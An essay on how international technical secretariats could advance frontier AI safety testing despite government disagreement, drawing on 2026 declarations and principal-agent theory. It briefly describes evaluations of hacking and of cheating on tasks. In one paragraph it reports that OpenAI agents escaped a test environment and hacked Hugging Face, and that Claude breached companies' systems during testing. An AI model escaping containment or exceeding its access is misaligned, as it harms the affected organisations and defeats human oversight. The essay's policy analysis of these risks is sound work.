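# How international technical secretariats could advance AI safety testing when governments disagree

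## International secretariats and the present disagreement over AI testing

International technical secretariats are the permanent professional staffs of international technical bodies. They run measuring stations, inspect factories, compare laboratories and report what they find. The governments they serve often quarrel, but some secretariats have kept testing and reporting for decades while their members were deadlocked. Something similar may now be needed for artificial intelligence. Several governments have set up national institutes that test the most advanced AI systems, usually called frontier models, for dangerous abilities. But governments disagree about whether testing should be compulsory, who should oversee it and who may see the results. It is an open question whether expert staff can advance AI safety testing while governments will not agree on rules.

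### Who decides and who does the work

How an international secretariat could advance AI safety testing when governments disagree depends on who inside the organisation may do what. Member governments make decisions in the *governing body*, which may be a council, board or assembly. The *secretariat* is the permanent professional staff, as distinct from the member governments. Its *mandate* is the written tasks and powers that governments give it, which determine what it may and may not do. An *expert committee* is made up of specialists who serve in a personal capacity and advise or decide on technical questions.

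Suppose the owners now want to repaint the hallway. Under *consensus*, they go ahead if nobody maintains an objection, and an international text passes in the same way. An owner who keeps objecting then has a *veto*, the power of one member to block a decision. A government may hold a veto by formal right, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council do, or because the body works by unanimity or consensus. The owners could instead agree to choose the paint by majority vote. Governments that give up national vetoes for majority voting are *pooling* their authority. The owners could also let the agent pick the colour and accept the result. This is *delegation*, in which members authorise an independent body or staff to act on their behalf.

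Real bodies often fall somewhere in between. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has an anti-bribery convention, and the body that serves the convention prepares assessments of how well each country follows it. According to an October 2026 essay in IPS Journal, these assessments pass under a "consensus-minus-one" rule, so a country cannot block a bad report on itself by objecting alone.

### What an AI evaluation is

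An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To measure hacking ability, for example, testers build a simulated company network, cut it off from the internet, give the model initial access and a goal, such as reading a file on a locked server, and record how far it gets. To measure tendency, they might set an ordinary programming task on which cheating is easier than honest work and count how often the model cheats. To find out what a model can be made to do, they try to persuade it to bypass its safeguards. All of these tests require elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability, such as by giving it better instructions, useful software tools, or more time. Without elicitation, a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough.

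Two competent teams can therefore test the same model and publish different numbers. One team may have an earlier version, or a version with the safeguards switched off. One may allow more attempts. If a model succeeds in 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so one team could correctly report 20% and the other 89%. Scores also vary by chance. With 50 tasks and a true success rate of 40%, the standard error of the score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), about 7 percentage points. If two teams each draw their own 50 tasks from the same large pool, their scores will differ by 10 or more points roughly a third of the time. So a government that dislikes a foreign test result can nearly always find something in the method to blame, unless the testers agreed on the method beforehand.

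### The September statement

On 21 September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement of world leaders during the UN General Assembly. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and independent evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

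Companies would have to test, while states would only have to explore. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds to be negotiated later.

The statement's first signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Dutch government published the statement the next day, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) then counted 21 countries and the Commission. It listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as the large countries that had not signed. The statement stayed open for endorsement. By October, IPS Journal credited the proposal to Finland, Norway and "more than 20 other countries", which suggests either a few late signatures or loose counting.

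According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre said he was responding to worries voiced by AI companies' own representatives. He compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, another signatory, argued that safeguards must cross borders because the risks do. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, added that cooperation needs practical work behind it and pointed to Singapore's own testing institute, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* recounts. The Dutch government also signed, and its AI strategy, which NL Digital Government summarises, presents international agreements as necessary for managing risk. The strategy also aims to make the Netherlands less dependent on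 other countries.

### The United States and China

The US government rejects global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." An American official had sounded more cheerful in July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official spoke of adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment".

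American domestic policy follows the same line. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and expressly states that it does not create a licensing regime. In September the main American AI companies signed an accord with the White House that is also voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

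The United States is still willing to work with some other governments on AI. In June, thirty-four other countries joined it in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. On 20 September, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. At home, President Trump's new AI task force announced in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

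Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026 in Shanghai, the organisation's provisional seat. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026), a Brazilian government specialist, sees it as a multilateral approach with a "Global South vision", and contrasts it with American governance by executive order and corporate blueprint.

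This offer appeals to governments, which were the only group to put capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN gathered before the Geneva meeting. Most other groups put safety first. China has also sought a role in testing. Tanner and colleagues record that a Chinese state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, used a UN summit in July to invite organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. China and the Nordic initiators therefore agree that there should be an international body for AI, and may even agree that models need testing, but they have different bodies in mind.

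### Paris and Manchester

France had stayed off the September list, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together some 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. He spoke of "real risks to our collective security" and called for joint action. The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) is more specific about testing than the September statement. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. They also see a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national testing bodies, in making results comparable.

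The Paris text is more cautious about authority. Companies are to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would help. The text has no timetable and no sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked means of enforcement.

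It is unclear exactly who signed the Paris call, because the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc names the same six. The Dutch copy adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) shows that those three attended the meeting, so the Dutch list may simply record attendance. They may also have signed late, because the text stayed open for signature. The wording also varies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but did not sign, and neither did China,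 Google or Meta.

After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange between countries on risk assessment and offered the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute. But Libnanews (2026) reports that she also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which puts her position close to cooperation without common rules.

Britain wants to broker common principles for AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September that Britain should act as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" and would make this the main business of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. This may explain why Burnham did not sign Støre and Stubb's statement, since a broker who has already signed one party's text has less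 to offer the others. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact in an announcement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact, which is so far only a proposal to negotiate, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Meanwhile, Britain has been making smaller arrangements. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, the two countries say they plan to share good practice in AI testing and evaluation, and that the document creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway had failed to get a British signature in September, seven weeks earlier.

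### Three disputes that are easy to confuse

Governments and experts disagree about how serious the danger is. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems during testing, after a configuration error gave it internet access. In October around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, cited such incidents in calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of security incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign the appeal. He regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Better testing could narrow this disagreement, since testers can measure whether a model can break out of a closed network, but it could not settle whether a poor country should spend its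 money on safety or on computers.

A government can take the danger very seriously and still want to keep control of the response. Ursula von der Leyen signed the September statement for the European Commission, but less than three weeks later the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. At the Security Council, many members worried about intruding on other UN agencies. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects to the whole approach, arguing in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on undisturbed, and that governments could enforce existing European law and computer-crime law today. He is right about the delay, but national enforcement does not help countries that have no such laws or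 no one able to test a model. Test results will not settle who should be in charge, and a secretariat that tried to do so would probably lose the support of half its members.

The last dispute is about who may see secret models and results, and even close allies disagree. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that in September the White House asked the two companies to withhold their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official explained that the developers were American companies and that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit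 a model. The British replied that no country could tackle such risks alone, and that the institute had tested another leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

The US government then reversed its position. The Business Times reported the change on 11 October in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, and LBC credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The British institute had working relationships with the companies and a government able to plead its case, but its access still depended on a decision in Washington. An international staff that included people from America's rivals would find access harder to get. The Paris promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings does not remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to decide which findings are sensitive.

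## Theory: how vetoes both limit and protect expert staff

Governments could decide among themselves which test findings are too sensitive to publish, or leave the decision to an international staff. Political scientists study such choices with principal–agent theory, borrowed from economics. A *principal* hands a task to an *agent*, who usually knows more about the task and may want something different from it. In an international body, the secretariat is the agent and the member governments are the principals. Having many principals who disagree complicates this relationship.

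### Why governments delegate and how they keep control

Pollack (1997), in *Delegation, agency, and agenda setting in the European Community*, used the theory to ask whether European governments still controlled the institutions they had created. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, restated the model and gave four reasons why governments delegate. Staff can check whether each government keeps its promises and tell the others. They can fill the gaps in a treaty, since no treaty foresees every case. They can write rules that are too complicated for ministers, or that need a regulator with no reason to be lenient with one country's firms. And they can control which proposals come to a vote, because in an assembly where everyone may propose anything, each losing side can reopen the last decision. Most of this carries over to AI testing. A treaty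 that spelled out test procedures would be out of date before it entered into force, and other governments may suspect a national institute of being lenient with its own country's developers.

Governments that delegate work to expert staff keep controls over it. Before the work starts, they can restrict the staff's tasks and procedures. Later, they can inspect the work through standing committees, which Pollack compares to police patrols, or wait for somebody to complain, as with a fire alarm. If they dislike what they find, they can cut the budget, replace senior officials, overturn a decision or rewrite the mandate.

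Monitoring takes time and money, so some of what staff do escapes notice. More importantly, the governments have to agree before they can punish staff, so staff who annoy some members while pleasing others may go unpunished for much of what they do. Rewriting a founding treaty requires unanimity and then domestic ratification, and Pollack calls this the "nuclear option", effective but hard to use.

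In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues distinguish *discretion* from *autonomy*. Discretion is the leeway governments mean to give staff when they write a mandate that names a goal and leaves the method open. Autonomy is the leeway staff have once all the controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a lot of discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results. It therefore helps to separate a staff's *formal autonomy*, the independence the rules grant, from its *autonomy in practice*, the independence it has in daily work.

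Hawkins and colleagues also argue that governments become less likely to delegate as their preferences diverge. Disagreement therefore makes it harder both to set up an expert staff and to discipline an existing one.

### A worked example with three governments

Suppose three governments must decide how strictly to test frontier AI models, on a scale from 0 (no testing) to 10. Government 2, Government 5 and Government 9 are named for the levels they prefer. Each wants the outcome to be as close as possible to its preferred level, and considers a point too strict as bad as a point too lenient. Each entry in the table is the distance between an outcome and a government's preferred level, so smaller is better.

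| Outcome | Government 2 | Government 5 | Government 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

**(a) Setting up the body by unanimity.** There is no testing yet, and any government can block it from starting. Government 2 prefers level 2, which is equally far from 0 and 4, so it will accept any level up to 4 but would rather have no testing than anything stricter. The others would go further, but 4 is the most they can get. *Veto Power* (Slapin 2011), a study of bargaining over EU treaties, derives the general rule that, starting from zero, a reluctant state's veto caps change at twice its preferred level. Whoever drafts the text decides where the result falls, up to that cap. Government 9 will propose 4 if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, while Government 2 will propose 2 if it drafts the text.

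**(b) Staff act first, and only unanimity can reverse them.** Suppose a mandate already lets the staff set the level, and they choose 8. Governments 2 and 5 want to lower it, but Government 9 refuses, so 8 stands. Any level from 2 to 9 would stand, because any change would make at least one government worse off. If the staff chose 10, all three governments would agree to lower it slightly, so staff who wanted the strictest possible testing would choose 9.

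Governments must agree unanimously both to set up a testing body and to overrule it, and they want the same things in both cases. The cases differ in what happens when governments fail to agree, which Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, calls the "default condition" or "reversion rule". He complains that theorists of unanimity had mostly neglected it. If governments can't agree to set up a body, there is no testing, but if they can't agree to overrule an existing one, whatever its staff chose stands.

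Governments can therefore remove the protection without changing the voting rule. If the mandate lapses every year unless all three governments renew it, Government 2 can again hold out for 0, and the staff cannot safely go above 4. A budget that all three must approve has the same effect if the staff cannot work without the money.

**(c) A majority can reverse the staff.** If two governments are enough to overrule the staff, the staff cannot keep the outcome at 8, because Governments 2 and 5 will vote to lower it. They cannot keep it at 3 either, because Governments 5 and 9 will vote to raise it. The outcome returns to 5, which no two governments would vote to change. Tsebelis and Garrett's *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* builds this model with seven governments in a row, numbered 1 to 7. If only a unanimous vote can overrule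 the staff, they can choose anything between the positions of governments 1 and 7. If a five-sevenths majority is enough, they must stay between governments 3 and 5. If a simple majority is enough, they can choose only the position of government 4. Pooling makes it easier for governments to take decisions, including decisions to overrule their staff.

**(d) Governments can leave.** Suppose each government leaves if the outcome is more than 4 points from its ideal, and the staff must keep all three. Government 2 will accept at most 6, and Government 9 will accept at least 5. The staff could choose any level from 2 to 9 when no government could leave, but now they can choose only from 5 to 6. If the governments accepted outcomes only within 3 points of their ideals, no level would keep all three.

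The staff's freedom depends largely on which governments they can do without. Without Government 2, they could choose anything from 5 to 9. Slapin considers the more ambitious members, who may threaten to go ahead without a reluctant one. If Government 9 offers membership at level 9, Government 2 would have to accept a level seven points above the one it prefers, so it will join only if staying outside would be even worse. But if Government 2 would rather stay out than accept 9, and its absence would hurt Government 9 badly, Government 9 will back down and give it a veto. The governments that signed the September statement on AI are in roughly Government 9's position. They could found a testing body without the United States, but most of the leading models they want to test are American.

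### What breaks the assumptions

The example assumes that governments know one another's preferences, can watch and reverse the staff without effort, and disagree only about strictness. Suppose instead that reversing a decision takes time and goodwill that each government values as much as one point of strictness. Under majority rule, the staff can then choose any level from 4 to 6 without provoking a vote. If the governments also disagree about who may see the results, there may be no combination of strictness and secrecy that every majority would leave in place. The staff would lose their safe level of 5 but might gain from choosing which proposal comes up last.

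A more serious difficulty is that Government 2 can foresee that independent staff might choose 9, so it has reason to refuse the mandate. Tsebelis and Garrett answer a similar objection by arguing that the legislation often exists already, and that legislators expect it to outlast the officials who first apply it. They add that restrictions on staff also need agreement, which is harder to reach under unanimity. These arguments work well for a body that has been running for decades but less well for a new one, since Government 2 can refuse to sign until the mandate contains a ceiling of 4. Any new AI testing body would therefore need Government 2's consent before it could have the freedom in (b).

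The freedom that vetoes give staff is useful only if they have something to carry out. Tsebelis and Garrett argue that between 1958 and 1987, national vetoes gave the European Commission plenty of freedom in how it carried out European laws, but governments passed so few laws that this freedom was of little use. The European Court of Justice did better because it had a founding treaty to interpret, and governments could overrule its interpretation only by unanimously changing the treaty. Like the Court, a testing staff with a general instruction to evaluate frontier models would already have a mandate to work from, whereas a staff that needed a fresh decision for every model could have little to do when governments disagreed.

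Even a court backed by a treaty depends on governments to comply. A single government can defy a ruling, withhold money or refuse access without winning a vote. When the White House asked American developers in September to keep new models from Britain's testing institute, it did not have to persuade an international council. In the example, the number the staff pick takes effect, but real testers who choose 8 may find that nobody gives them a model to test.

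The vetoes that protect good staff also protect bad policies. Scharpf's example was the European Community's farm policy, which kept prices high and produced surpluses that governments paid to store, destroy or dump abroad. The policy took up 65 per cent of Community spending in 1984. Hardly anyone defended the results, but changing the policy required the consent of governments that benefited from it. AI tests go out of date much faster than farm prices. If governments wrote a list of tests into a treaty, a single government could block changes to it even after every new model had passed the tests. Leaving the methods to the staff or to an expert committee would be safer.

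### Influence without a vote

So far the staff have had the authority to choose a level. Many secretariats lack that authority, but they draft the papers that governments discuss. Pollack separates two kinds of agenda setting. The *formal* kind depends on rules, and is strongest where governments can adopt a proposal more easily than they can amend it. In the example of three governments with no testing in place, suppose that only the staff may propose a level, two governments can adopt it, and all three must agree to amend it. The staff can then propose 9 and have it adopted, because Government 9 likes it best, Government 5 prefers it to 0, and Government 2 cannot stop it. This outcome is above the staff's earlier ceiling of 4, even though they have no power to decide.

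Few governments would agree to such a rule on AI, so *informal* agenda setting probably matters more. Staff do this by defining a problem and offering a solution when governments are unsure what they want. They are more likely to succeed if governments respect their expertise, if they negotiate well, and if they wait patiently for the right moment. The method works badly on governments that are already well informed. Pollack found that the European institutions had little influence on the 1997 Amsterdam treaty negotiations because the governments knew the issues as well as they did. An AI secretariat would likewise be more useful to countries that cannot test models themselves than to the United States or Britain.

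Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, two American scholars of international organisations, put more weight on expert authority. Governments and the public tend to defer to officials who follow impersonal rules and control specialised information. This deference gives staff the power to define categories. If they define what counts as a serious AI incident, for example, they also influence what governments later argue about. In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore were at least as interested in how expert authority goes wrong. Staff may come to treat procedures as ends in themselves, or keep widening their mission.

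Tsebelis and Garrett doubt that a reputation for neutrality can do much to protect staff whose findings a government dislikes. Other scholars had argued that the European Court could push integration forward behind a "mask" of legal reasoning. Tsebelis and Garrett thought it odd that academics could see through the mask while governments, with far more at stake, supposedly could not. But a government that knows the staff have views of their own may still find it embarrassing to attack a careful measurement, so expertise can make staff harder to overrule.

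Peter Haas, a political scientist who studied the clean-up of the Mediterranean, looked beyond the secretariat to the specialists who advise each government. He used the term *epistemic community* for a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to judge evidence, and what governments should do. Such a network can change what governments want. If the scientists who advise Government 2 persuade it to prefer 3 instead of 2, the most that unanimity allows rises from 4 to 6. Under majority rule the same shift changes nothing, because Government 5 is still in the middle. Where there are vetoes, staff should therefore focus on persuading the most reluctant member. This is harder for AI because the experts disagree too, as they did over October's appeal for an international body.

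Staff can also get work done through others, which Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call *orchestration* in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). An organisation finds partners that already share its aims, such as scientific bodies or campaign groups, and supports them with money, information or public endorsement. The partners then do what the staff have no authority to do. Abbott and his colleagues expect orchestration to be more common where member governments disagree and supervise the staff loosely. A secretariat whose council could not agree on compulsory testing might still publish a test protocol and help willing national institutes use it. However, it could not force institutes to use the protocol, and an institute that relies on its own government for money and models is not much freer than the secretariat.

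Governments that want to go ahead can also take the question to a body with a different voting rule. Several did this after a Security Council veto ended an investigation into chemical weapons in Syria.

### Staff who design the next body

Most of the theory so far assumes that governments write the rules. In *The Making of Global Governance*, the political scientist Tana Johnson noticed that the staff of existing organisations often help to write the rules for new ones. Johnson's first example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. In 1985 staff at the UN Environment Programme wanted a new international institution for climate change, but the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states wanted to leave the subject to their own agencies. Two years later the Reagan administration proposed the panel, and other states quickly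 approved the plan.

The United States led the panel's design but still found it hard to control. Two UN agencies provide part of the panel's funding, so the United States had less leverage than usual from withholding contributions. In 2002 the Bush administration refused to nominate the panel's American chair for a second term and sent diplomats abroad to campaign for an Indian economist. The economist won and promptly criticised American environmental policy, as the previous chair had done.

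Johnson argues that staff have reason to make new bodies harder for governments to control, and that they succeed most when they already have some independence and can find allies. Busby (2015), in *Are states losing control to IOs?*, a review of Johnson's book, identifies voting, funding and oversight as the areas where staff try to build in this protection. Johnson and Urpelainen (2014), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, report that staff gain discretion over the design of new bodies even when they openly oppose what states want. This finding is hard to reconcile with simpler versions of principal–agent theory, in which governments trust staff less the more the two disagree.

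Johnson expects the argument to hold less well when an issue directly affects a state's security or survival, or when the negotiations involve only a few capable, like-minded governments. Both exceptions could apply to frontier AI, because governments increasingly treat the most capable models as a security matter and a small group of countries has most of the testing skill. Climate science in 1987 may therefore be too encouraging a precedent.

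### Powerful states and self-serving staff

Realists, who explain international politics by the power of states, think most of this discussion is irrelevant. As Lall summarises their view in *Beyond Institutional Design*, international institutions reflect what powerful states want and do little to change how states behave. A realist would say that the example should not have given the three governments equal weight. They would expect that if Government 2 pays most of the budget and hosts most of the developers, the staff will test as strictly as Government 2 wants, regardless of the rules.

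The dispute over British access to American models fits this view well. The climate panel fits it less well, though a realist could answer that Washington tolerated the panel because its reports bind nobody. But if powerful states will tolerate unwelcome reports that do not bind them, then even on realist terms a staff that measures and publishes has some room to act. It may not have enough room to test secret models, since that could require a government's permission, which climate scientists do not need to read published papers.

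The public-choice objection comes from economists who assume that officials pursue their own interests like everyone else. Roland Vaubel and Axel Dreher argue that staff use their independence to increase their budgets and influence at the expense of the governments that pay them. In AI testing, staff might exaggerate dangers because frightened governments pay for more tests, or soften their findings so that companies keep supplying models.

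Lall thinks this objection wrongly blames officials. Those who want bigger budgets do best when their organisation is seen to work, and many officials believe in its aims. The larger problem, in Lall's view, is that governments set up an organisation for a common purpose and then use it for national ones. Organisations resist this better when they have formal partnerships with groups outside governments, and when their work is so technical that governments can't easily interfere.

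Lall's argument is persuasive for a body that delivers food or vaccines, where outsiders can see roughly whether it succeeds, but it is weaker for AI testing. A government that receives a reassuring report about a model cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or the testers were careless. The technical complexity that keeps governments from interfering also keeps them from noticing bad work. Other experts would therefore need to check the testing staff's work, for instance by having several laboratories repeat the same test.

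### What theory cannot settle

We cannot tell from theory which of these accounts is right, partly because they often predict the same behaviour. Suppose a secretariat has chosen 5 for ten years and no government has ever tried to overrule it. The staff may be choosing 5 because they know a majority would reverse anything else, because a powerful member told them to, or because they believe 5 is correct. Staff would be quiet and governments contented whether governments had perfect control or none at all. To tell the difference, researchers need cases in which staff and governments wanted different things, or comparisons across many organisations.

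Whether any level of testing keeps all governments in depends on whether they would tolerate a distance of 4 points or only 3, and nobody knows the figure for AI. Their tolerance may also change. A government may see a hacking test as a technical measurement at first but later treat the result as military intelligence, particularly if the model did well.

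## Statistical comparisons and surveys across many organisations

Economists who think international officials mainly serve themselves expect an organisation to perform worse as its staff gain freedom. If governments are the bigger problem, more staff freedom should improve performance. Lall tested these predictions on 53 organisations in 2017. *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall, 2023) extended the work to 54, including the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, with ratings from 2008 to 2018.

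It is hard to compare the performance of a food agency with that of a trade forum, so Lall relied on donor governments' assessments of the organisations they fund. The article used British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish assessments, and the book added those of a joint network of donors. The assessors looked mainly at whether each organisation achieved its goals and managed its money well. The British and Australian teams also consulted charities, companies and people in poorer countries.

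To measure autonomy in practice, Lall surveyed senior officials and got an answer from every organisation. Lall asked mostly factual questions about whether staff propose new policies, draft the budget and set the governing body's agenda, and whether the governing body usually decides by majority or by unanimity. Lall combined the answers with the share of income from sources other than governments to give each organisation a score from 0 to 6. For formal autonomy, Lall scored the same points using each organisation's treaty and written rules.

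### Autonomy on paper and in practice

Written rules were a poor guide to daily work. The two autonomy scores had a correlation of only 0.35 in the article (1 would mean perfect agreement) and about zero in the book. In almost half of the organisations, at least one governing body worked by consensus although its rules provided for majority voting. Staff often did more than the rules required, setting the governing body's agenda in about 90% of cases although they had to in only 55%.

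Organisations with more autonomy in practice had better performance ratings, while formal autonomy hardly mattered. In the article, which scores performance from 0 to 1, each extra point of autonomy in practice went with a score 0.111 higher (allowing for chance, the plausible range is roughly 0.05 to 0.17). Each extra point of formal autonomy went with a score 0.018 higher (−0.03 to 0.06). On the different performance index used in the book, one standard deviation more autonomy in practice, about one point, went with a score 0.73 higher, enough to move an organisation from the middle of the ranking to the 74th percentile. One standard deviation more formal autonomy went with a score 0.03 higher, enough to move it to the 52nd percentile.

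We cannot tell from these results whether vetoes protect staff. Lall counts majority voting as a source of autonomy because it prevents any single government from blocking what staff propose. But vetoes can also stop governments from reversing what staff have done, so an organisation that abolished vetoes could gain up to a point on Lall's scale while its staff lost their best protection.

### Why Lall blames governments

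Lall compares governments' use of shared organisations for national ends to a problem in monetary policy. A government may sincerely promise low inflation and later be tempted to break the promise, so it gives control of interest rates to an independent central bank. Governments can also promise independence to an international organisation's staff, but no higher authority can make them keep the promise. For example, the United States and other large food producers helped found the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), then vetoed its staff's plan for a world food reserve because they feared lower prices.

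The same thing could happen in AI testing. Governments might all agree to publish test results before anyone knows whose models will do badly. A government whose leading developer then failed the first test would have a reason to want the results kept secret.

Organisations with freer staff get better ratings, which is real evidence against the public-choice view. It is weaker evidence that government interference causes the failures, because these organisations might be rated highly for other reasons.

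One objection is that the ratings come from donors, who are among the governments Lall accuses. Lall replies that biased donors would favour organisations they control, which would make autonomy look less beneficial than it is. The donors also tended to agree with one another. In the article, the average correlation between two governments' ratings was 0.49, and the ratings' correlation with surveys that captured views from developing countries was similar, at 0.44.

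This is a fair answer to the worry that each donor has its own favourites, but rich donors may share preferences. The book's five best-rated organisations were the World Bank, its private investment arm, an infrastructure fund, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The bottom five included UNESCO and the UN's trade and industrial development bodies. Most of the top five deliver money or supplies, while much of the bottom five's work is advice, training and meetings. Donors may find it easier to see the value of a vaccination than of a meeting. They may also prefer organisations they can influence. The United States, for example, has enough votes to block major decisions at the World Bank. Lall's results still held after controlling for an organisation's field and whether it belongs to the World Bank Group.

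Good performance may also increase autonomy, because governments have less reason to interfere with staff who do well. Lall tried to separate the two effects by predicting each organisation's autonomy from features such as its tasks and partners, then checking whether predicted autonomy was associated with better performance ratings. It was, and the estimated effect grew. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy now moved an organisation from the middle to the 86th percentile of performance. Better performance also seemed to increase autonomy, but only 8 of 21 estimates of this effect were statistically significant.

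Lall concludes that autonomy has the stronger effect. Its effect is certainly more consistent, but I doubt the numbers show that it is larger.

On average, a rise in autonomy from the middle to the 95th percentile was associated with performance one standard deviation better. The method assumes that tasks and partners affect ratings only through autonomy, but partners can improve an organisation's work directly, as Lall acknowledged in 2017, and donors may prefer some tasks to others. The result held when Lall left partners out of the calculation, but donors' preferences for certain tasks could still have affected it.

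### Partners, and work that is hard to watch

If treaties do not give staff autonomy, Lall's first alternative explanation is alliances with charities, companies, research bodies and other international organisations. Partners who depend on an organisation's work have a reason to defend it. They can lobby ministers at home, publicise interference, and supply money and information that governments would otherwise control. In Lall's book, an increase of one standard deviation in such alliances was associated with 0.49 points more autonomy in practice. The measure of alliance depth excluded purely symbolic partnerships. Here too, the influence may run both ways, since staff who control their own agenda are freer to take on partners.

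The other possible source of autonomy is work that governments find hard to monitor. Lall sorted organisations by six common tasks and estimated how much each task raised or lowered their autonomy in practice, on the scale from 0 to 6.

| Task | Example | Difference in autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Designing interventions | The IMF sets conditions for its loans | +1.23 |
| Running field operations | UNICEF delivers aid to children | +1.12 |
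| Allocating money | The World Bank lends for development projects | +0.51 |
| Building capacity | The UN's industrial agency transfers skills and equipment | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Monitoring compliance | The International Labour Organization collects states' reports on labour conventions | −0.37 (not significant) |
| Facilitating agreements | The World Trade Organization hosts trade negotiations | −1.09 |

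The article measured technical difficulty more directly, by the share of senior managers with a graduate or professional qualification in the organisation's field. A rise in that share from 0% to 100% was associated with 0.91 points more autonomy.

Where AI testing belongs in the table depends on what the international staff does. If the staff ran its own tests, diplomats would find the work at least as hard to follow as the conditions of an IMF loan. If the staff only compiled reports from national institutes, its work would be closer to the International Labour Organization's monitoring, and it could probably expect less freedom. The same secretariat might do both, and have much more freedom in testing than in compiling reports.

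Lall's data cannot confirm this guess. Most of the 54 organisations work on development, health, humanitarian aid or the environment. The data leave out the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical plants and those that compare measurement laboratories. Lall also warns against applying the results to organisations with small budgets and memberships or a narrow subject, and a new AI testing secretariat could easily have all three.

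### Counting decisions

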